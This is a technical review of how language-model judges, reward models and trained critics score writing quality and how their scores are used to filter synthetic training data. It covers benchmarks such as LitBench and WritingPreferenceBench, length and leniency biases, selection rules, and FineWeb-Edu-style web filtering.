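$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(b + \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{d})$$

Here **d** lists the judge's attribute comparisons, **w** contains the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability in the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows how often each version's choice matched the reference label.

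| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighted, 256 labels per source | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuned, all training labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Reweighted, all training labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |

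Fine-tuning on 256 labels per source, about 4,350 in total, did not help on average. Fine-tuning on all of the roughly 37,500 training pairs improved every model, and the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter judge outperformed the prompted 27-billion-parameter judge.

Reweighting is the better choice when labels are scarce, but it takes far more compute. The full version needs 174 calls per pair, one for each attribute in each order, while a version with six attributes needs 12.

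The test pairs came from the same 17 sources as the training pairs, so the results show only that training helps on familiar kinds of material. They don't overturn Huang and colleagues' conclusion. Training on 16 sources and testing on the seventeenth would show whether the benefit carries over to unfamiliar material. This matters for a writing filter because a critic trained on press releases and lesson plans will eventually have to score other kinds of text, such as eulogies.

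Small models that are only prompted to score text can be much worse at it than their consistency suggests. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and had nine people score the same answers. The questions covered facts, instructions, maths, reasoning and writing.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
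|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score above people's | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores almost perfectly, but they were on average 23 points higher than people's scores. With a cut-off of 50, it would typically accept an answer that people scored at 30. A developer who checked only the consistency of its scores would miss this error, and the model with less stable scores was the better judge.

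The human raters in this study agreed unusually well, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. All the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and many of its failures were presumably plain to any reader. The judges' failure to notice them is worrying, but the test is little evidence of how the judges would rank competent answers. Neither judge was trained to grade, so the study also doesn't test how a fine-tuned critic of the same size would do.

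### Whether longer answers win

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, each model at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, which seems at first to support the common criticism that automatic judges reward length.

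A correlation like this can arise without any bias toward length, because an answer that covers all four parts of a question is longer than one that covers two and deserves more marks. If the judges rewarded length for its own sake, writers who were generally wordier should also have earned more marks overall. Lin found that they did not, and found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family.

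The comparison between writers is a sensible test but a small one, with six configurations of only two models. No people graded the answers. Lin instead checked the judges with two constructed answer sheets, one empty and one containing the official answers. The judges at least scored these extremes correctly, giving the empty sheet zero every time and the official answers 99.0% of full marks on average.

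The good result may also be due to the official answers. Lin removed parts of the marking scheme from 12 questions and had the judges regrade the same answers. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges are interchangeable and near 0 when the score depends on who graded.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
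| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Despite the paper's title, the rubric's criteria and score levels contributed nothing measurable on these questions once the judge had the official answer. Without either, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks.

Six of Lin's questions, mostly free-form writing, came from exams that published no marking criteria and at most a model answer. Reliability on those was only 0.466, because the judges gave all the answers almost the same mark, not because they disagreed more than usual about each one. The standard deviation was 4.3% of full marks, compared with at least 22% for the other groups of questions. A filter needs the differences between answers that these judges failed to find. Lin's result on length therefore can't rule out length bias in judges' scores for prose such as letters, essays and short stories, where no official answer constrains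 the score.

Longer responses can also score higher on the criteria even if the judge isn't biased toward length. Goel and colleagues saw their model's plans grow much longer in early training runs, and they note that a longer plan is more likely to address more of the criteria. They set a limit of 750 words. A developer of a writing filter could also limit length, or at least compare the average length of the responses the critic keeps with those it discards.

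A preference for longer answers is not always a mistake. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred response tended to be the wordier one in one of their datasets, Nectar, and the less wordy one in another, PPE Best-of-K. A critic trained on the first would look biased toward wordy responses when tested on the second. A fair test checks whether the critic rewards length more than the intended readers do, so a developer needs judgments from those readers.

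## Scoring the quality of writing

The intended readers of a text often disagree about it too. In *ESSAYBENCH* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators compared pairs of Chinese essays written by language models. All three gave the same verdict (one essay, the other or a tie) on 58.1% of pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 36.9%. By those figures, two annotators picked at random would agree about 70% of the time. Even a critic that always predicted the majority verdict would differ from about one in six individual verdicts.

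There are many good ways to write the letter about the school pool, and there is no answer key to score it against. One letter might open with the dates and another with an apology, and parents would disagree about which is better.

### Stated requirements and literary merit

Part of scoring writing is easier because the request states some of what the text must do. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this part separately. They took writing requests with requirements on content, style, format and length, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer each request several times, first with every requirement and then with one more deleted each time. Each deletion should make the text fit the original request less well, so the number of deletions gives a correct ranking without anyone judging the prose.

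People's rankings had a correlation of 0.957 with the expected order. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on pairs made in the same way reached 0.946, and a prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached 0.936. WritingBench's critic reached 0.806, below the 0.854 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. Wu and colleagues trained the critic to score one criterion at a time, so its result may depend on which criteria it received. A correlation of 0.806 still means it put about 90% of pairs in the right order.

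No scorer discussed below does nearly as well on literary merit, meaning qualities such as originality, voice and emotional effect. A letter can meet checkable requirements, such as including every date and staying under 300 words, and still be dull.

School essays fall in between, since teachers mark them against a published scale but have to use judgment. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared marks from five prompted open models with human marks on three collections of essays. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts an error of two points four times as much as an error of one. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 when it gave each essay a single overall mark. When it gave six separate marks to essays by learners of English, it reached 0.57 for cohesion but only 0.20 for grammar.

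The model's grammar marks averaged 1.04 points below the human raters' on a five-point scale. The raters probably made allowances for the writers being learners, which the prompt didn't mention. Like the strict judges of research plans, a model that marks this low is safer in a filter that keeps the top-scoring half than in one with a fixed cut-off.

Kucia and colleagues also found that full descriptions of each score level raised agreement on the single overall mark from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered average agreement on the six separate marks from 0.32 to 0.24. At least on the essays with one overall mark, the model's marks correlated less with word count (0.47) than the human raters' marks did (0.71).

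### LitBench and its Reddit votes

For fiction, the largest set of human preferences comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as the better story. This produced 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 later ones for testing.

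Raw vote counts are a poor label, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs in which the vote counts differed by less than 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, because an older story has had more time to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

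These steps mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on a much larger dataset built without regard to posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained without length balancing, levelled off at 70% and gave the longer story a much higher score in most cases.

| Scorer | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained reward model that returns only a score | 78% |
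| Trained generative reward model, verdict only | 78% |
| Trained generative reward model, reasoning before the verdict | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted (best of ten) | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 58–60% |

Training took models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from not much better than guessing to five points above the best prompted judge. That judge dates from early 2025, so the lead may not hold against current models.

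Upvotes are useful as labels because they come from people who chose to read the stories and are free to collect. But readers also vote for jokes, authors they already like and whatever suits the forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, while many losers felt dry. They also trained a simple model on 32 interpretable features of the pairs, which predicted 61.2% of the votes. Among the features they list, sustained first-person narration counted most against a story. A critic that learned this preference could reduce the number of first-person stories in a training set, regardless of their quality.

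### From 78% to 56.4%

The same researchers then tested their reward model on new stories in a way that closely resembles filtering. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 online workers from a group of 46 compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

This result is disappointing because the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart. With about 460 judgments, the margin of error is at least four or five percentage points, so the true figure could be close to 50% or a little over 60%.

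The 78% measures the model's agreement with a verdict pooled from many voters, and the 56.4% measures its agreement with individuals, so the 22-point gap doesn't necessarily mean the model became less accurate. Suppose the model still picked the majority's favourite in 78% of the new pairs, and that readers split 62 to 38 on a typical pair. Individual readers would then agree with the model 0.78 × 0.62 + 0.22 × 0.38 = 57% of the time. Disagreement among the workers could therefore explain the whole gap, but Fein and colleagues don't report how often the workers agreed with one another. The workers may also have had different tastes from the forum's readers.

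Other evidence suggests that some of the drop is real. The paper's best model did little better than guessing on the four public sets of writing comparisons that include machine-written text. On a fifth set, where people wrote both texts, it was right 66.8% of the time. It seems to have learned something about human prose that doesn't carry over to the output of language models, which is all that a filter for synthetic training data scores.

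### Learning from editors

Those five sets make up the Writing Quality Benchmark, which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled from 4,729 judgments. To train a scorer for it, they used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by professional writers. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. An edit is a more informative label than a vote because the two versions have much the same content and differ mainly in the quality of the writing.

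The best scorer was a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, which has about 0.4 billion parameters. It learned both to pick the edited version and to predict the scores. It averaged 74.3% across the five sets, compared with 64.3% for o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o.

| Set | What it compares | Trained on edits | Trained on LitBench | o3, prompted | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI text | 99.8% | 50.2% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
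| Art or Artifice | Long stories, some by AI | 80.6% | 47.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and expert edits | 72.6% | 47.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts, crowd votes | 51.0% | 53.8% | 59.6% | 48.4% |

Synthetic Mirror inflates the edit-trained model's average. The human text is always the better one in that set, so Pangram, a commercial AI detector, scored 100% without assessing quality. Without Synthetic Mirror, the edit-trained model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. GPT-4o chose the AI version in over 92% of Synthetic Mirror's pairs, so it would be poor at filtering out machine-sounding prose. On LM Arena, the only set in which every text is a complete response by a model, the edit-trained model did no better than guessing.

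Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested selection directly, with better results than LitBench's. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each drafted 50 short texts, and a version of the same model fine-tuned for editing wrote 20 edits of each draft. The scorer discarded any edit it rated below the draft, then selected the highest-rated one. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the scorer's selection for each request, with three writers ranking each set. The scorer's selection had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26.

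Individual writers preferred the text the scorer rated higher 66% of the time. Agreement was 55% when the two scores were within half a point of each other and 80% when they were more than three points apart. A filter built on this scorer would work best by discarding texts that score far below the rest, since its ranking of texts with close scores agrees with writers only slightly more often than chance.

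The scorer's task was easier than that of LitBench's reward model. It was trained on the same kind of edits it was tested on, and its human judges were trained writers, like the editors it had learned from.

### Whether reasoning helps

In LitBench, a trained critic scored six points lower when it reasoned before giving its verdict. WritingPreferenceBench appears to show the opposite. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*. They built it from 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, all written by language models, in genres from poetry to product manuals. They first removed texts that had factual errors or bad grammar, or that clearly failed to follow the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and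 the scores differed by at least one point.

Reward models that return only a score averaged 52.7%, and prompted judges averaged 53.9%. The headline figure of 81.8% for reward models that reason before scoring is the English result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
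| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |

The three reasoning models come from one family, yet their English scores differ by up to 25 points. The second-best of them did no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason. RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons, scored 44.7% in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Reasoning didn't help the prompted judges either. o3 scored 48.1% on the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, without extended reasoning, scored 68.7%.

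The benchmark also has problems. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long preferred texts accounts for much of the gap. A scorer that rates longer texts higher would benefit from this gap, whereas LitBench's balancing removes that advantage. The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The large differences in scores between genres should also be read with caution because some genres may contain few pairs. AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, for example, is what a model would score by getting 2 of 11 pairs right.

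LitBench's comparison comes closer than WritingPreferenceBench's to isolating the effect of reasoning, because all of LitBench's trained models learned from the same Reddit pairs. The score-only models in WritingPreferenceBench were general-purpose reward models, and one of them was built for maths. They may have failed because nobody had trained them on literary preferences.

Li and colleagues' tests of EnGRICH, the method that also rewards a critic for the quality of its critique, support this explanation. On LitBench, the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model they tested scored 65.1%, while UltraRM-13B, an older model that only returns a score, reached 69.8%. The model family that did best on WritingPreferenceBench therefore had no advantage on LitBench's Reddit stories.

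How a critic learns to reason also matters. LitBench's reasoning critic learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with the votes only 70% of the time when used as a judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on LitBench stories. They took their labels from a 32-billion-parameter judge they had trained on the votes.

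| Training of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons | Agreement with the larger judge |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating a larger model's reasoning | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts | 83.2% |

Judges trained to reason with reinforcement learning also beat judges fine-tuned to give only a verdict, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. LitBench's result is therefore evidence against training critics to imitate reasoning, but only weak evidence about reasoning that critics develop through trial and error.

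The 83.2% can't be compared with LitBench's 78%, however, because it measures agreement with another model. That model matched the votes on 79% of test pairs, so the small judge could match them on anything from 62% to 96%. The reasoning judges had higher agreement, but when Raychev and colleagues used each kind of judge to train writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better model in seven of eight settings. The larger judge made these comparisons, and it also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share the verdict-only judges' preferences. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

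Training critics on another model's explanations can help when labels are scarce. Chakrabarty and colleagues had only 1,000 edited paragraphs for training. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 57.6% on their benchmark when trained on verdicts alone, and 67.3% when it also learned to write explanations in the style of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reached 70.2% when the explanations were part of its training input and it had to produce only the verdict. That version neither received nor wrote explanations at test time, so the benefit came from training with them. LitBench's critics had 43,827 pairs to learn from and presumably needed such help less.

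EnGRICH fits this picture. Its gains on writing were real but modest, even though its training data included some LitBench pairs.

| Test | Model | Before training | Reward for verdict and format only | Full EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| LitBench | Gemma3-12B | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| LM Arena | Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| LM Arena | Gemma3-12B | 59.6% | 61.9% | 65.2% |

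Fine-tuning on human critiques alone lowered both models' LitBench scores by two to three points. The full method falls well short of the 78% that a specialised critic reached on Reddit stories, but its 65.2% on LM Arena is higher than any scorer's LM Arena result in the five-set table above. For a filter that scores only fiction, the evidence better supports a verdict-only critic trained on thousands of fiction preferences, which also takes much less compute to run than one that writes out its reasoning.

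### Whose taste a critic learns

A critic trained on pooled votes learns which kind of text wins most often. Suppose 60% of parents prefer a warm letter and 40% a plain one. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss would score the warm letter about 0.4 higher, which correctly represents a 60% chance of winning. But a filter that keeps the higher-scoring letter of each pair would keep the warm one every time, so the smaller models' training set would contain none of the plain letters that 40% of parents prefer.

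How often this happens depends on how far individual tastes differ from the average. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), a benchmark of stiff, repetitive AI prose, warns that rankings by human vote depend heavily on who votes. Its main evidence comes from *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026), which ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of 115 frequent voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers. The average correlation between a voter's ranking and the ranking from all voters was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings.

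Differences in taste can't explain the gap between the two figures, because both come from the same people's votes. Noise is a more likely cause, so 0.04 doesn't necessarily mean that the overall ranking is useless to a typical voter. Some of these voters had cast only 25 votes, and even a voter with 60 would have judged each chatbot about six times. After so few comparisons, someone whose taste matched the average exactly could easily end up with a very different ranking. The voters were also judging general conversation, where two people may ask for quite different things.

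Direct comparisons of the same texts are better evidence, and they show partial agreement. The Chinese essay annotators would agree about 70% of the time. Agreement is much lower on some questions of style. Roongta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairs of annotators judged whether texts were "slop", and their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.15 to 0.29. Roongta and colleagues' own public vote on 18 models was too noisy to confirm or contradict their ranking.

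Clearer criteria for each genre can bring a judge model's scores closer to readers' shared taste. Gao and colleagues wrote separate criteria for argumentative, narrative, descriptive and expository essays, and gave more weight to the more advanced qualities. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the correlation with the annotators' ranking of seven models rose from 0.75 under general criteria to 0.82. With GPT-4o it rose from 0.63 to 0.73, but with DeepSeek-V3 it stayed at about 0.67.

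Because of the remaining differences, the developer has to choose whose judgment counts, deliberately or not. LitBench's critics learned the taste of Reddit readers who enjoy a twist, and WritingBench's critic learned Claude's. When Chakrabarty and colleagues later extended their scorer to human prose, they made their choice openly, giving every paragraph by five prizewinning authors a 10 and every paragraph by creative-writing students a 7.5. None of these groups resembles parents who are still learning English, so a developer filtering school letters would need to collect at least some comparisons from those parents.

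## What a filter does to a training set

Even a critic trained on the right readers' judgments only produces scores, so the developer still needs a rule for which examples to keep. The student's training data can differ greatly between two rules, even if both select the same number of examples from the same pool.

### Selection rules

The simplest filter keeps every example that scores at or above a fixed threshold, such as 7. A small change in the threshold can greatly change how much data passes. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, comes from a pool of 15 trillion tokens that a small model scored from 0 to 5. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens (9%), while a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion (36%).

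The developer can instead keep a fixed share of the pool, such as the highest-scoring half. This fixes the number of examples, and a harsh critic and a lenient one produce the same set if they rank the examples the same way. If the developer applies the rule separately to each topic, it keeps the best half of the eulogies and the best half of the press releases, even if the critic scores eulogies lower.

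A filter can also pick the best of several responses to the same request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this rejection sampling and describes it as very widely used but poorly documented. In that version, a reward model scores the responses, and the teacher and the student are the same model.

Suppose a teacher answers three requests four times each, and the developer wants to keep three of the twelve responses.

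| Request | Scores | Three highest overall | Best for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line reminder about a school trip | 9.0, 8.8, 8.6, 8.4 | 9.0, 8.8, 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Letter about the pool | 7.4, 6.6, 6.1, 5.5 | – | 7.4 |
| Eulogy for a retired teacher | 6.8, 6.0, 5.2, 4.4 | – | 6.8 |
| Average score | 6.9 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

Keeping the three highest-scoring responses gives the higher average, but the student would train only on reminders. Those reminders are only 0.1 points better than the teacher's average reminder, whereas the best responses to each request are 0.8 points better than the teacher's average for that request. The filter therefore selects better answers when it compares responses to the same request, but partly selects easy requests when it compares across requests. You can't tell which happened from the average score of the filtered set.

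Picking the best of four responses requires the teacher to write four for every one the student uses. It also keeps a response to every request, even if all four are bad or the request makes no sense. A developer can remove the worst of these by also discarding responses that score below a low threshold.

### How much a filter can improve a pool

The figures in this part are illustrations, because nobody has measured all the quantities they need.

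Start with a critic that only passes or fails. Suppose 60% of a pool is good, and the critic passes 85% of the good examples and 25% of the bad ones. The filter keeps 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 61% of the pool, and 0.51 / 0.61 = 84% of what it keeps is good. The same critic has different effects on better and worse pools:

| Good examples in the pool | Share kept | Good examples among those kept |
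|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 59% |
| 60% | 61% | 84% |
| 90% | 79% | 97% |

In every row, the filter keeps 85% of the good examples and 25% of the bad ones, which multiplies the ratio of good to bad by 3.4. In a pool of 24,000 examples that is 60% good, it discards 2,160 good examples and keeps 2,400 bad ones. A second critic with the same error rates and independent errors would multiply the ratio by 3.4 again. The remaining examples would then be 95% good, but only 46% of the original pool would be left.

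For graded scores, assume that quality and score each follow a normal distribution, that they have a correlation of r, and that no scores tie. If someone draws two responses at random, the difference in their quality and the difference in their scores also have a correlation of r. The chance that both differences point the same way is:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

WritingBench's critic agreed with annotators on 83% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of r = sin(0.33π), or about 0.86. The top half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the top half by score therefore raises average quality by 0.8r, or 0.69 standard deviations for this critic.

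That result applies to a pool as varied as the one in the test, and a single teacher's responses differ much less. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error, and the errors are equally large in both pools. Then:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Here σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and of the critic's error. If σ_q is 1 in the mixed pool, an r of 0.86 implies that σ_e² is about 0.35. If σ_q is only a third as large among one teacher's responses, σ_q² falls to 1/9, or 0.11, and r falls to √(0.11 / 0.46) = 0.49. The critic would then agree with annotators on only 66% of pairs, although its errors are no larger.

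The improvement shrinks because r is lower and the responses have less quality to gain. The table gives the rise in average quality, measured in standard deviations of the mixed pool.

| Share kept | Mixed pool (r = 0.86) | One teacher (r = 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1.51 | 0.29 |

Even keeping only a tenth of one teacher's output would bring less than half the improvement that keeping half of the mixed pool does.

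Several of the assumptions are doubtful. WritingBench's annotators could declare a tie, which the formula doesn't allow. Their verdicts are an imperfect measure of quality, and the quality of prose may not fit on one scale. The figure of one third is a guess. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. A narrower pool makes the critic's ranking worse unless the critic's errors shrink along with the differences between responses.

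### How much of a score depends on the request

The calculation above leaves out differences between requests, because both responses in each WritingBench pair answered the same request. Landesberg measured those differences in the study where GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 requests. They accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same request.

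Differences within requests contribute 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A single cut-off applied to such a pool would therefore, under the normal model, raise the average reference score mostly by changing which requests are kept (about 87% of the rise), with only 13% coming from keeping better responses to the same requests.

The correlation within requests, r, also predicts how well a judge picks the best of several responses. Choosing with a perfect judge gains the full difference in quality between an average response and the best one. Under the normal model, choosing with a real judge gains r times that difference. In Landesberg's test of five judges on 500 requests, the results were within six percentage points of this prediction.

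| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within requests | Share of the possible gain from choosing among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A developer who looks only at the overall correlation will usually overestimate how well a judge ranks responses. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the GPT-5 test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 ranked the original responses no better than before. Rescaling the judges' scores to fit the reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but barely changed which response the judges picked, because rescaling keeps the scores in the same order.

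Most of these responses came from different models or different instructions. In a pilot with 24 requests, one model wrote all the responses to each request under the same instructions, as is typical when filtering training data. The overall correlation was 0.70, but choosing the top-scoring of four responses achieved 2.2% of the possible gain. That figure could easily be far off with so few requests, but it is another reason to test a critic on the actual teacher's responses.

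### Filtering the requests

Some filters are meant to discard requests, because requests written by a model can be contradictory or impossible to answer. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) used the scores of responses to decide which requests to keep. A model reads two example requests, lists what they have in common, plans a new one and writes it. It then writes several responses to the new request, and a reward model scores them. The request's score is the lowest of these.

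The lowest score is a sensible warning sign, since a confusing request will probably produce at least one bad response. But so will a clear request that is hard to fulfil, so filtering on the lowest score favours easy requests. It can also favour some topics over others. When Yu and colleagues applied one threshold to all the requests, the mix of topics shifted because typical scores differ between topics. So they had the model write 32 requests from each pair of examples and kept the one with the highest score, which left 5,000 of the 160,000 requests.

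They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences between responses to the requests. The table shows the model's average win rate on two tests of general instruction following, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Source of the requests | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| Model, without planning | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| Model, with planning | 53.9% | 54.7% |

Filtering helped most with requests written by people, which Yu and colleagues attribute to human data being noisier. For requests written by the model, planning made far more difference than filtering. Filtering the planned requests raised scores on AlpacaEval but lowered them on Arena-Hard.

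For maths and science questions, the researchers could also check answers. They kept a question only if its original answer matched the model's most common answer in fresh attempts. This left 2,926 of 5,000 questions and raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 57.2%. The lowest-score rule reached 56.2%. Training on 10,000 questions that passed the same check raised accuracy to 58.7%, so the number of examples still mattered after filtering.

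The lowest-score rule doesn't always help. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a similar filter on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, lowered average benchmark scores by 1.08 points for a Llama model and 0.67 for a Qwen model. A filter based on whether the preferences were coherent raised the scores by 0.72 and 0.37 points, respectively.

### Rare topics and lost variety

A single cut-off removes a disproportionate share of rare material that scores a little low. Suppose 480 of 24,000 examples are eulogies, and their scores average one standard deviation below the rest. If the filter keeps the top half of the whole pool, it keeps about 16% of the eulogies, or 76. If it keeps the top tenth, it keeps about five. Taking the same fractions within each topic would keep 240 and 48 eulogies.

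The critic may give eulogies low scores for reasons unrelated to their quality. It may have had few eulogies in its training data, or its criteria may suit business writing better. Selecting by topic corrects for this only if the developer has labelled the topics, and the filter may still remove text in an unusual style within a topic.

A filter also affects training simply by shrinking the dataset. A student that trains for the same number of steps on half the data repeats each example twice as often. The developer can avoid this by starting with a larger pool, but then the teacher must write more responses and the critic must score more. The teacher must write two responses for each one the student uses if the filter keeps 50%, as WritingBench's does, and ten if it keeps 10%.

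### Filtering at the scale of the web

FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, is the best-known dataset made by filtering a huge pool of text with a small model that copies a large model's scores. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 web pages for educational value. The prompt, reproduced in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), gives a page one point for some basic educational information and more points the more suitable it is for teaching. The researchers asked about school-level teaching so that highly technical pages would not score highest.

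They then trained a linear regression on top of an existing text-embedding model, using 410,000 of the ratings. Unlike a critic, the resulting classifier can score only educational value. At a threshold of 3, it had an F1 score of 82% on the remaining 50,000 pages. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher with the share of pages rated 3 or higher that were selected. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

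To test the filter, the researchers trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters, one on 350 billion tokens from the full pool and the other on 350 billion from the filtered set. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how discarding 91% of the pool would affect a developer who needs more than the 1.3 trillion different tokens that remain.

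The filter also raised the share of pages on education, history and politics, and lowered the share on business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on the filtered set was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, and worse at predicting general web pages and social media. This helps a model pass exams but probably makes it worse at writing dialogue.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how far such scores depend on style by having a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) moved from rejected to accepted. That is a large shift for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of tokens. Two similar classifiers showed larger rises in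 average score.

Part of the rise may be deserved, since the rating prompt mentions disorganised presentation and incoherent writing as weaknesses, and rewriting would fix both. But Llama's ratings also seem too generous. When master's students rated 100 pages with the same instructions, they scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

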